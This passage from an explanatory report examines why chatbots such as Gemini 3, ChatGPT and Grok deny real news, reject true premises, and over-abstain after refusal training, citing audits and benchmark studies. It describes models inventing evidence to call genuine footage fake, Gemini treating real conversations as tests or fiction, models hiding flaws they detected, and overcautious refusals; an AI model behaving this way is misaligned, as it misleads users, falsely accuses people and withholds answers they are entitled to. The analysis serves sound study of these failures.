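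Questions about surprising events may be especially hard to route. A question about American troops seizing a foreign president looks like one with a false premise, which a model could correct from memory. This is a guess, because the companies don't disclose how their routers work. Perplexity's spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that its chatbot failed because the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that it spent less computing power on the answer. If so, the mistaken flag led the chatbot to dismiss real news as misinformation.

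Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a knowledge cutoff, while CJR called them a product defect. CJR's view is more convincing for a consumer app, because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will decide when to search, and users can't see the signals behind that decision. It's less convincing for software that uses a model through a developer interface, where the developer may have to turn search on, which Karpathy had forgotten to do.

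### Treating the present as fiction or a test

In text written before 2025, almost everything about 2026 was a forecast, a plan or a story. A model trained on such text could easily learn that a date later than its training data is a sign of fiction. That would be a poor rule for any released model, since every real conversation with it takes place after its training cutoff.

Gemini 3 treated real events as fiction when Alice Blair, who writes a nonfiction newsletter about AI, asked it to edit her work. The system prompt gave the correct date, but the model's reasoning, which Google shows users in lightly summarised form, described her newsletter as a "purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date" and treated GPT-5, by then three months old, as an imaginary model. The suggestions she received gave no hint of this, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, so a user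 who didn't open the reasoning would not have found out.

According to Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, the model may fall back on its training data when a developer supplies context that contradicts real-world facts, such as a statement that crabs are fictional. This is sensible when the context is false, but accurate news from after the training cutoff can also contradict the training data. Google evidently expects some confusion about dates, since a template for Gemini 3 Flash that Tabbit reproduces from Google's guidance includes the line "Remember it is 2026 this year."

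Chatbots sometimes doubt real events even after searching the web. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives examples from February 2026, three months after Gemini 3's release. Its author asked who led the Department of War, and Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning, Gemini wrote that search results dated 2026 suggested "alternate reality or satire". When the author asked about an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* that the vice president had hosted, Gemini called the search results "almost certainly simulated" in its reasoning and concluded that the question was probably a test.

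These doubts appeared in Gemini's reasoning and rarely became denials. The author found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though it wasted a lot of effort doing so. It answered as if the present were real without accepting that it was. On another occasion, it could act on its doubts and tell the user that the news is satire.

### Rival explanations for Gemini 3's doubts

Users have suggested several hypotheses to explain this behaviour. Testing them properly would require training several versions of the model, which only Google can do.

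Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini too heavily on evaluations. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. If many of the tasks are artificial, the model may come to treat any conversation as an artificial task. Blair thinks this habit could have raised Gemini's benchmark scores, which would have left Google with no reason to remove it. When she asked, Gemini often gave a probability above 99% that it was in a simulated environment. During a casual coding task, it gave a probability between 10% and 65% that it was in an evaluation. This is weak evidence, because asking a model whether it is being tested introduces the idea.

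A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wonders whether the doubts are a side effect of protecting Gemini against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of the model. Attackers often do this by telling the model a strange story about its situation, and a model trained to resist such stories might also reject real news that sounds strange. That would explain why Gemini distrusts search results and documents that users supply. It doesn't explain as well why Gemini doubted the date in its own system prompt, which normally comes from the company or developer running the model.

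Another commenter proposes that nobody taught Gemini to expect surprising news, as a person would after months in a remote cave. A model may need training examples of this situation, which the commenter thinks would be easy to add. This is the simplest account of Gemini's doubts about dates. It doesn't explain why Gemini would suspect it was being evaluated during a coding task that required no recent information, so Blair may be right about part of the problem too.

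### How a false accusation comes with invented evidence

Karpathy's images were genuine, so the "dead giveaways" that Gemini found in them can't have been signs of fakery. Once a language model has called a picture fake, it will most likely go on to list reasons, because reasons usually follow such a verdict in human writing. Articles about spotting AI images describe many telltale signs, such as garbled lettering or odd fingers. Thumbnails are small and heavily compressed, so almost any of them will have a blurred detail that resembles one of these signs.

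A detail is evidence of AI generation only if it's more common in AI images than in genuine ones. Nothing in Karpathy's account suggests that Gemini had made this comparison. A model that reasons before it answers can still make this mistake. If it assumes the year is 2024, it will conclude that a Wikipedia entry about 2025 is forged, and then point to details in the entry as signs of forgery.

More documents may not help the user either. Suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the user made up the date, and a news article from 2025 is 50 times more likely to appear if the date is real. After one article, the probability that the user is right rises from 0.1% to about 5%. Two more articles of the same strength would raise it above 99% if they were independent. But all three come from the same user, and somebody willing to forge one could forge the others. If the model assumes this,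 the probability stays near 5%.

A chatbot doesn't necessarily do this calculation, but the calculation suggests why a search succeeded when Karpathy's mounting evidence had failed. Search results come from a tool that the user doesn't control. If the model treats the whole conversation as a test, though, even search results become less convincing, because whoever set the test could have faked them too.

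Gemini 3 Pro was also unusually unlikely to decline a question it couldn't answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the firm Artificial Analysis, the model at its release gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it didn't get right and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5.1 at its high setting gave wrong answers to 51%, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. A model that rarely declines to answer is likely to give a reason even when it has none.

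ChatGPT's reasons for denying the Maduro raid were vague enough to fit any surprising news, but invented evidence can also be very specific. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station that people were sharing as footage of a missile strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT replied that the video matched footage from an Israeli news outlet, and gave the date of the post and the name of a street in Tel Aviv. Such details make an answer look carefully checked. Here they supported a false location, but a chatbot could produce similar details to support an accusation.

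### Genuine footage and true statements that chatbots rejected

In February 2026, Full Fact's reporters began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about claims they were checking, once shortly before publishing each fact check and again afterwards. One check concerned a real video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates that was circulating with a false caption. Gemini 3.1 Pro called the video AI-generated, both before and after Full Fact published the correct explanation.

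That post was misleading, but Gemini misidentified the problem. Old footage with a new caption is a common form of misinformation, but the people who filmed it fabricated nothing. A chatbot that calls such a video AI-generated falsely accuses them, even though the post is misleading.

Full Fact also mentions an earlier case involving a video from London's Metropolitan Police that showed the crowd at a "Unite the Kingdom" rally. Grok told users the footage was from a 2020 anti-lockdown protest, in effect accusing the police of passing off old footage as new. The police had described the video correctly.

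Chatbots can also deny statements that were really made. Grok wrongly claimed that the party Reform UK had not said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. In another exchange, it attributed to Zohran Mamdani a remark he hadn't made. After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected this but added that Mamdani wasn't the mayor of New York, although he was. Grok 4's training data end in November 2024, a year before his election. An answer can therefore take its main point from a recent article and the rest from outdated training data.

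The companies dispute how far these results apply to ordinary users. Google said that Full Fact had tested out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same false claims when the company tried them. OpenAI made a similar point about the developer channel and added that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A chatbot that receives only a link may not have seen the video, but in that case it shouldn't give a verdict on it, and ordinary users paste links too.

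### How common denials are now

Of the 39 errors Full Fact listed from the first five months, 19 involved a chatbot treating an AI-generated, edited or fictional image or video as real. Only four were plain denials of something true, and two of those were the repeated verdict on the market fire. This suggests that chatbots accept fakes far more often than they reject genuine material, but the counts aren't error rates. Fact-checkers mostly investigate false claims, which gives chatbots many chances to accept a fake and few to reject something real.

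A test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has the same limitation because it included only false claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were better than search engines at not repeating them. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

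The largest recent test of chatbots on real news is an audit by Suzgun and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC reports published the same day in six languages. The share of correct answers was 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 95.0% for Grok 4 and 93.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. The older GPT-4o mini scored lowest, at 69.0%.

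The audit removed two of the main causes of denial by leaving search on and stating the date in each question. With search off, the chatbots answered only 51% to 61% of the American and Canadian questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The audit also had no way to record a denial as such, because each question assumed the event had happened and asked about a detail, such as a figure or a place.

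The study gives a rough idea of how often chatbots put their own assumptions ahead of what they find. Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. More than 70% came from finding no relevant source or from using a different source with different details. Only 123 came from overriding the retrieved evidence, which is 8% of the errors and about 1% of all answers. Gemini 3 Pro did this the most, in 21% of its errors and about 1.3% of its answers. Most overrides probably weren't denials, because the category also covers mistakes such as replacing a reported number with a more standard one.

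Suzgun and colleagues also tested how four of the chatbots handled false premises. They altered one detail in real news stories, for example by crediting a statistic to the wrong organisation, and added an option for insufficient information. The table compares the results with those on ordinary questions.

| Chatbot | Ordinary questions answered correctly | False premises noticed | False-premise questions answered correctly |
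|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |

Chatbots that detected a false premise didn't always answer correctly. Claude often detected that something was wrong but failed to find the right facts or chose the wrong option. Grok often found the right facts without detecting the error in the question. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

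This makes it less likely that ChatGPT's answer about Maduro came from a general tendency to distrust users. OpenAI's models can accept a false detail and deny a true event, perhaps because the detail sounds plausible and the event doesn't. If so, denials will be most common for the most surprising news, which is also the news people most want to check. The false-premise test can't confirm this, since every question in it contained an error. Tests that mix true and false statements could confirm it, but so far they have mostly used established facts.

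The risk of denial is probably also higher where search works poorly. Every chatbot in the audit did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. Excluding GPT-4o mini, the error rate was still about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% in the others, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). The chatbots understood Hindi well but often failed to find the local article and relied on English sources. Someone who asks about an incident that only Hindi newspapers have covered is therefore more likely to get an answer based on irrelevant search results. The audit doesn't show how often such an answer would be a denial.

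Individual reports suggest that chatbots can still deny major events months later. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long conversation, published in April, in which ChatGPT disputed Maduro's capture three months after the raid. One blogger's experience can't show how often this happens, and the companies have since released newer models. But by April a single search would have turned up thousands of reports of the capture, so the confusion of the first few hours can't explain this denial.

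## Fact-checking prompts that make models reject true statements

Unlike the news audits, tests that mix false-premise and true-premise questions can show how often models reject true statements. In these tests, the same model may accept nearly every true premise or challenge most of them, depending in large part on its instructions.

### Checking a question's assumptions step by step

In the usual procedure for catching false premises, a language model lists the assumptions in a question, judges each one true or false, and then either answers the question or corrects the mistake.

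The benchmark Syn-QA2 includes the question "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" In the first step, the model extracts the assumption that Frank was Goethe's mother. In the second, it sees that assumption on its own and must reply only "true" or "false". Goethe was born in 1749, 180 years before Frank, so the model replies "false". In the third, the model receives a prompt stating that the question contains this false assumption and instructing the model to correct it.

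Syn-QA2 makes such questions by taking a fact from the database Wikidata and swapping one of the names. The true version would name Goethe's mother, Catharina Elisabeth Goethe. If the model can't confirm in the second step that she was his mother, it may reply "false", and the third prompt will then tell it to correct a mistake the user never made. The model may then deny a true fact, even if it would have answered "1749" when asked directly.

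The procedure challenges a question if the checker labels any of its assumptions false, so one wrong verdict is enough to make it challenge a question whose assumptions are all true. If a checker accepts 90% of true assumptions and its errors are independent, a question with three true assumptions goes unchallenged only 73% of the time.

### Better at false premises, worse at true ones

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) measured both kinds of error in Google's Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models, using four benchmarks. Besides Syn-QA2, these were (QA)², which consists of real search queries, CREPE, which comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and Cancer-Myth. Cancer-Myth contains questions about cancer that a language model wrote, many of them based on common myths.

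The simplest method, plain answering, gives the model the question with no mention of false premises. Self-Dual-Critique adds an instruction to look for errors first. FP Identification asks whether the question contains a false assumption and, if the model answers yes, tells it to explain what is wrong. Three methods extract the assumptions and check them, differing in how they phrase the assumptions or pass on the result. The researchers also tried optimising the prompt automatically, fine-tuning a model, and switching off parts of a model that earlier work had linked to false-premise errors.

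Gemini 3 Flash graded every answer from 1 to 5. On a false-premise question, 5 meant a full correction and 1 meant the answer ignored or reinforced the error. On a true-premise question, 5 meant a normal answer and 1 meant the answer rejected the premise. The table shows Gemini's results when it was itself tested with three of the methods, without retrieved documents. The first figure in each cell is the share of false premises it missed, and the second is the share of true-premise questions it wrongly challenged. Both figures count answers that scored 1 or 2.

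| Benchmark | Plain answering | Extract and check | FP Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | 70% / 0% | 43% / 32% | 8% / 95% |
| (QA)² | 16% / 2% | 12% / 8% | 3% / 86% |
| Syn-QA2 | 24% / 8% | 7% / 27% | 12% / 50% |
| CREPE | 29% / 0% | 29% / 4% | 17% / 60% |

Methods that caught more false premises generally also challenged more true ones, though not always. On Syn-QA2, FP Identification missed more false premises and challenged more true ones than extracting and checking did. On CREPE, extracting and checking caught no more false premises than plain answering did.

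The examples used to optimise a prompt can affect how often a model wrongly challenges true premises. When the researchers optimised Gemini's prompt using only false-premise questions from Cancer-Myth, Gemini missed 3% of false premises but wrongly challenged 75% of true-premise questions. When they used both kinds of question, it missed 50% of false premises and wrongly challenged 3% of true-premise questions.

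The most extreme result came from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which then challenged every true-premise question in Cancer-Myth. Its false-premise training examples were all about cancer, while its true-premise examples came from a general question set, so the model could do well in training by treating any question about cancer as mistaken. On CREPE, where both kinds of training question came from the same forum, the fine-tuned model wrongly challenged only 5% of true-premise questions but missed 82% of false premises.

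Which method is best overall depends on how many real questions have false premises. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found false premises in about 13%. They then weighted the average scores accordingly:

overall score = 0.13 × (score on false-premise questions) + 0.87 × (score on true-premise questions)

On Cancer-Myth without documents, Gemini's plain answers scored 4.63 overall, averaging 2.19 on false-premise questions and 5.00 on true-premise ones. Extracting and checking scored 3.80 overall, and FP Identification scored 1.66. Wang and colleagues conclude that plain answering is the best method overall, although the prompt optimised on both kinds of question did about as well as plain answering on Cancer-Myth.

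The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure of 13%. With a sample of 100 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%, but on Cancer-Myth, extracting and checking would score better than plain answering only if about half of all questions had false premises. The conclusion depends more on the assumption that a point lost on either kind of question does equal harm. At a 13% base rate, extracting and checking would be better if a point lost on a question with a false premise mattered at least seven times as much as a point lost on other questions. That is conceivable in medicine, where a patient may refuse treatment because of a myth but can usually ignore a needless correction. The researchers acknowledge that patients may also have false beliefs more often than ChatGPT's users in general.

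### Why the checker rejects true assumptions

To find the weak step, Wang and colleagues gave the models correctly extracted assumptions to judge instead of having them do the extraction. Gemini recognised nearly all the false assumptions but also rejected many of the true ones. The table shows the shares of true and false assumptions that Gemini judged correctly.

| Evidence supplied | Cancer-Myth, false | Cancer-Myth, true | Syn-QA2, false | Syn-QA2, true |
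|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 32.8% | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Four retrieved passages | 95% | 26.7% | 95.0% | 67.7% |
| All available passages | 98% | 25.0% | 95.0% | 66.0% |
| Web search | 96% | 31.0% | 93.7% | 76.3% |

The small models were even more one-sided. On Syn-QA2 without documents, Google's Gemma 4 E4B correctly judged 98% of false assumptions but only 9% of true ones, which is close to answering "false" every time. Reasoning before the verdict didn't help Gemini and, on Cancer-Myth with all the passages, cut the share of true assumptions it accepted from 25% to 13%.

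Wang and colleagues argue that the checker rejects whatever it can't prove. This is the closed-world assumption again, applied to missing proofs instead of missing database records. It would explain why retrieved passages made Gemini stricter, since a passage that doesn't mention a fact can look like evidence against it. But if that is the reason, web search should have helped a lot, and Gemini accepted slightly fewer true assumptions on Cancer-Myth with web search than with no evidence.

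Some of the rejections on Cancer-Myth may have been reasonable. In one question, a man says that his pregnant wife has breast cancer and that her oncologist has recommended ending the pregnancy. The researchers recorded the assumption as "terminating the pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment". That may be true for this patient but is doubtful as a general rule, because doctors can often treat breast cancer during pregnancy. It is reasonable for a checker given only the general statement to reject it. Syn-QA2's assumptions are plain facts that don't depend on context, so its 74% is probably a fairer measure of Gemini's ability.

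The checker recognised 93% of Cancer-Myth's false assumptions when the researchers supplied them, but the full procedure missed 43% of them, so the checker can't be the only weak step. The model presumably often failed to extract the false assumptions.

Requiring a one-word verdict probably makes the problem worse, because a checker that is unsure has to choose a side. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had the small model Llama 3.1 8B judge 500 claims from memory with "Not Enough Evidence" as an option, and it chose that option for 47% of them. They also found that the model sometimes refused to write a passage supporting a claim it took to be false. A fact-checking system that uses such passages to search for evidence would then favour evidence against the claim. Neither result shows how many of Gemini's wrong rejections would disappear if it could reply "can't tell".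 Testing that would require giving it the same assumptions with and without the third option.

### How models treat true premises in ordinary answers

Models usually accept true premises when they aren't told to look for errors. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, such as books, films or restaurants. The requests in each pair were nearly identical, but one had a flaw. In one pair, a user wants Sunday breakfast at a restaurant whose listed hours include Sunday mornings. In the valid request, the user asks whether the restaurant will be open. In the flawed one, the user says it is closed on Sundays and asks for alternatives.

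The models wrongly criticised 24 of 4,400 valid requests, or 0.55%. They noticed the problem in 2,176 of 4,400 flawed requests, or 49%. Some requests were flawed because they left out details the user should have supplied. In the full benchmark, the models noticed 10% of these omissions but 63% of contradictions.

Some models apparently detect an error but don't mention it. Chen and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of seven models, and in 27% of the cases where the reasoning identified a flawed premise, the final answer did not. So in ordinary conversation, models seem to have a higher threshold for challenging a user than for identifying a possible mistake.

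*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in 20 models that can interpret images. Each conversation began with three questions that described an object in a photo correctly. Later questions described it wrongly, for example by calling a train a bus. The models wrongly corrected about 1% of the accurate descriptions. They corrected 56% of errors about what the object was, 41% of errors about features such as its colour, and 15% of errors about its location. The accurate questions always came first, so the test can't show whether catching one mistake makes a model more likely to dispute the user's later accurate statements.

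In both tests, the model could check the premise against a list or photo it was given. Without such evidence, a model has to rely on memory, but wrong challenges can still be rare. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the small model that Apple builds into its devices. It gave confident answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, but wrongly declined only about 0.7% of 150 answerable ones.

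Models wrongly challenge true premises more often when the facts are obscure. Even with plain answering, Gemini challenged 8% of true-premise questions on Syn-QA2, which covers many little-known people and works. Among the small models, without documents, Gemma challenged 21%, Llama 3 8B 31%, Qwen2.5-7B 37% and OLMo 3 7B 57%. On CREPE's everyday questions, none of these four challenged more than 2%. An ordinary prompt therefore doesn't protect users who ask about something the model has barely encountered. This lack of exposure may also be why chatbots deny recent events.

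### How much the instruction matters

Wang and colleagues cite Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, as evidence that models have a strong prior toward rejecting assumptions, true or false. Wagner's results support this only in part. He gave two small models 240 questions from CREPE, half of them with false premises. Under an ordinary prompt, neither model explicitly disputed any premise. When he added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering, Llama 3.1 8B disputed 74% of the false-premise questions and 57% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5-7B did no better than guessing, disputing 76% of the false-premise questions and 78% of the sound ones.

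Some of the corrections were plainly invented. One answer stated that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, "is not an antibiotic". Models told to report errors can evidently invent them, as Gemini did when it listed signs of forgery in genuine photos.

But Wagner also asked models directly whether a question rested on a false premise, and most of them leaned heavily toward no. The average probability Qwen2.5-7B gave that a question was sound was 93% for sound questions and 84% for false-premise questions. A model with a fixed tendency to reject assumptions would not do this. Wagner concludes that the instruction to correct errors changes how readily a model disputes a premise without improving its ability to tell true from false. His comparison is good evidence for this because he changed only the instruction, not the models or questions.

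The wording of the instruction matters a lot. Self-Dual-Critique also tells the model to look for errors, but in Wang and colleagues' test it led Qwen2.5-7B to challenge only 10% of CREPE's true-premise questions, compared with 78% in Wagner's. Wagner's prompt asked for very short answers, which may have left the model little room to answer normally after raising a doubt. The two studies also scored answers differently. Under Self-Dual-Critique, Gemini 3 Flash challenged 5% of true-premise questions on CREPE, but 27% on Cancer-Myth and 29% on Syn-QA2. A stronger model can apparently follow such an instruction sensibly on everyday questions but not on difficult ones.

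Retrieved documents can affect a model's judgments as much as instructions do. When FP Identification asked Qwen2.5-7B whether CREPE questions contained false assumptions, the model wrongly challenged 2% of the questions with true premises. With four retrieved passages added to the prompt, it wrongly challenged 89% of them, while the share of false premises it missed fell only from 77% to 55%. This pattern fits the idea that the model treats missing support as disproof.

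These differences affect how much users can trust a model's challenge to a question. If 13% of questions had false premises, 93% of challenges would be justified at the error rates from *RPCBench*, compared with only 16% at those of Llama 3.1 8B under Wagner's instruction. The tests used different questions and models, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a developer who adds a line about false assumptions to a prompt could make most of the resulting corrections wrong.

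### What wrong verdicts do to readers

People who read a wrong fact check sometimes believe it. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw a fact check by ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot, below each headline. ChatGPT rated four of the 20 true headlines as false, three as true and 13 as uncertain.

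When ChatGPT called true headlines false, belief in them was 12.75 percentage points lower among participants who saw its fact checks than among those who saw none. This estimate is based on only four headlines and a model that is long out of date.

ChatGPT was also unsure about two of the false headlines, and belief in these was 9 points higher among participants who saw its comments. Saying "I can't confirm this" avoids a false accusation, but readers may take it as a sign that a story is plausible.

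Overall, ChatGPT's fact checks didn't significantly change how well participants told true headlines from false ones. Fact checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mainly because participants believed more of the true ones. ChatGPT's fact checks were unlikely to have the same effect because they confirmed only three true headlines.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52% by counting every "unsure" as an error. ChatGPT gave a definite verdict on 25 headlines and was right about 21. The 52% figure obscures the fact that the other four were all true headlines that ChatGPT called false.

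A later experiment, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), let participants talk to a live chatbot about headlines from the previous six months. Wrong verdicts again significantly affected what people believed, but the overall results were more favourable to AI fact-checking than those of DeVerna and colleagues. The researchers suspect this is because their chatbot could search the web, the headlines were more recent, and participants could ask questions instead of looking at screenshots.

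Better accuracy means fewer readers see a wrong verdict, but those who do may have no way to recognise it. Pandey and colleagues compared confident right and wrong answers from Apple's model on 15 features visible to users, such as length, hedging and stated confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer, a classifier using these features would rank the right one higher only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

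## How training against hallucination could produce too much doubt

A prompt that tells a model to look for errors can make it reject true statements, but only while the prompt is in use. Training could have a more lasting effect. Developers train models to stop inventing facts, largely by teaching them to say "I don't know". A model that learned this too broadly would doubt real things as well as invented ones. Several experiments show that such training can make models withhold answers they know. There is much less evidence that it makes them deny that real things exist or accuse people of inventing them.

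### Why models guess

Models guess partly because guessing scores better than admitting uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares them to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Even a model that is only 10% sure of an answer scores 0.1 points on average by giving it and nothing by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

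Training against hallucination is especially likely to produce too much doubt about obscure facts. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training against hallucination will therefore focus more on questions about obscure subjects than on other questions.

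### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, *t*, in their instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has probability *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2 points and should abstain.

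This rule doesn't reward excessive doubt. A model that abstains when it is 95% sure gives up 0.8 points on average. The rule would also penalize false denials if the test included real but obscure items, because "there is no such paper" is an answer and loses three points if the paper exists. But a grader that counts every denial as an abstention would deduct nothing for a false one.

In practice, models follow the rule badly. Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that Kalai's team later tested four leading models with a version of it. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too readily. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

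### Refusal tuning

In refusal tuning, developers ask a model questions with known answers and sort its replies into right and wrong. They then train it to repeat the right ones and to replace the wrong ones with a refusal such as "I don't know".

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured the side effects of training a model to refuse questions in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They distinguished two kinds of error. In the first, the model has little information about the subject and guesses. In the second, it draws on a strong but misleading association, as when it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made the first kind of error and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. When tested on new questions, it refused 82% of those on which it had made the first kind of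 error before training, but also 28% of those on which it had made the second kind and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

The last two figures are nearly the same, so among answers that drew on strong associations, whether the model refused had almost nothing to do with whether its answer was true. Cheang and colleagues explain this by showing that the model's internal signals mostly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, and only weakly whether what it recalls is true. Familiarity still helps predict when a model should abstain. Llama's original answers were right only 5% of the time for the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, compared with 52% for those with the most.

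Refusals can also spread to subjects outside the training data. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on one set of factual questions, Pararel, and tested it on three others. They compared R-Tuning, a standard form of refusal tuning, with their own method, FiSCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning. FiSCoRe samples ten answers to a question and rewards the model for saying "sure" when at least half agree with the answer given, and "unsure" otherwise. It also rewards the model for being right. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly, counting "unsure" as an abstention.

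| Test | Before training | R-Tuning | FiSCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pararel (used in training) | 48.8% | 40.5% | 59.4% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% |
| Natural Questions | 37.1% | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| SciQ | 65.3% | 14.6% | 52.4% |

On the training set, R-Tuning lowered the share of questions the model answered correctly by about 8 percentage points. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, the drop was 42 points, and judging by the paper's other scores, most of the lost correct answers became abstentions rather than errors. FiSCoRe preserved far more of the model's knowledge, so R-Tuning's method, rather than the aim of reducing hallucination, caused much of the loss. But without FiSCoRe's reward for correct answers, the model abstained on almost every question, because it could earn full marks by giving a poor answer and calling it unsure.

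Older commercial-scale models show a similar pattern. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark, in which Llama 3.1 405B wrongly refused 56.77% of answerable questions in one test. It also had the lowest hallucination rate when it answered. The model dates from 2024, so its figure is weak evidence about current ones.

### Reinforcement learning with credit for abstention

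A common scheme for reinforcement learning gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this rewards answering over abstaining whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, however hard the questions are. *TIAR* instead varies the reward for abstaining, from 1 point when all the model's attempts at a question fail to −1 when they all succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search the web, lowers the reward for abstaining whenever a batch of answers contains more abstentions than expected. Both methods are meant to keep models from abstaining too often.

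The danger of training in too much doubt is greatest when answering every question would lose points. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and a model has a 95% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. It earns an average of 0.8 points when it answers an easy question and loses 2.2 when it answers a hard one, so answering everything loses 0.7 points per question. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which earns 0.4 points per question overall. Abstaining on everything scores zero, which is worse than 0.4 but still clearly better than −0.7.

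*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can get stuck with the model answering almost no questions. The same parts of the network control whether the model answers easy and hard questions, so training it to abstain on hard ones also pushes it to abstain on easy ones. Once the model almost never answers, there are almost no examples from which it could learn that answering would be rewarded. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but its effect weakens at the same point for the same mathematical reason.

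They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 500 easy questions held back from training. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from nearly 100% to less than 1%. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run that differed only in removing the rewards for hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. This is strong evidence that those rewards made the model stop answering easy questions. The average reward rose while this happened, so a developer who watched only that figure would have thought the training was working.

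A larger version of the model also collapsed but began to recover after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers had deliberately built a training mixture in which answering every question lost points, and the model had to commit to answering or refusing with its first word. They note that other teams have used a penalty of 1 and reduced hallucination without runaway refusal.

A trained model may also ignore the threshold. In an earlier attempt to train one model to follow any threshold stated in the prompt, the model abstained about equally often whatever the number. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this to GRPO, a popular training algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If two answers are right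 and two are wrong, a penalty of 1 for wrong answers gives scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1, while a penalty of 9 gives 1, 1, −9 and −9. After this adjustment, both sets become 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the model can't learn that one penalty was nine times as large.

He and colleagues removed the division and reduced the largest penalties to keep training stable. When they raised the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, their model abstained more often (about 49% of the time, up from 19%), and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. Training can teach a model to adjust its caution. But 81% was still below the 90% target, so the model was answering too often at that threshold.

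### Abstention that depends on the wording

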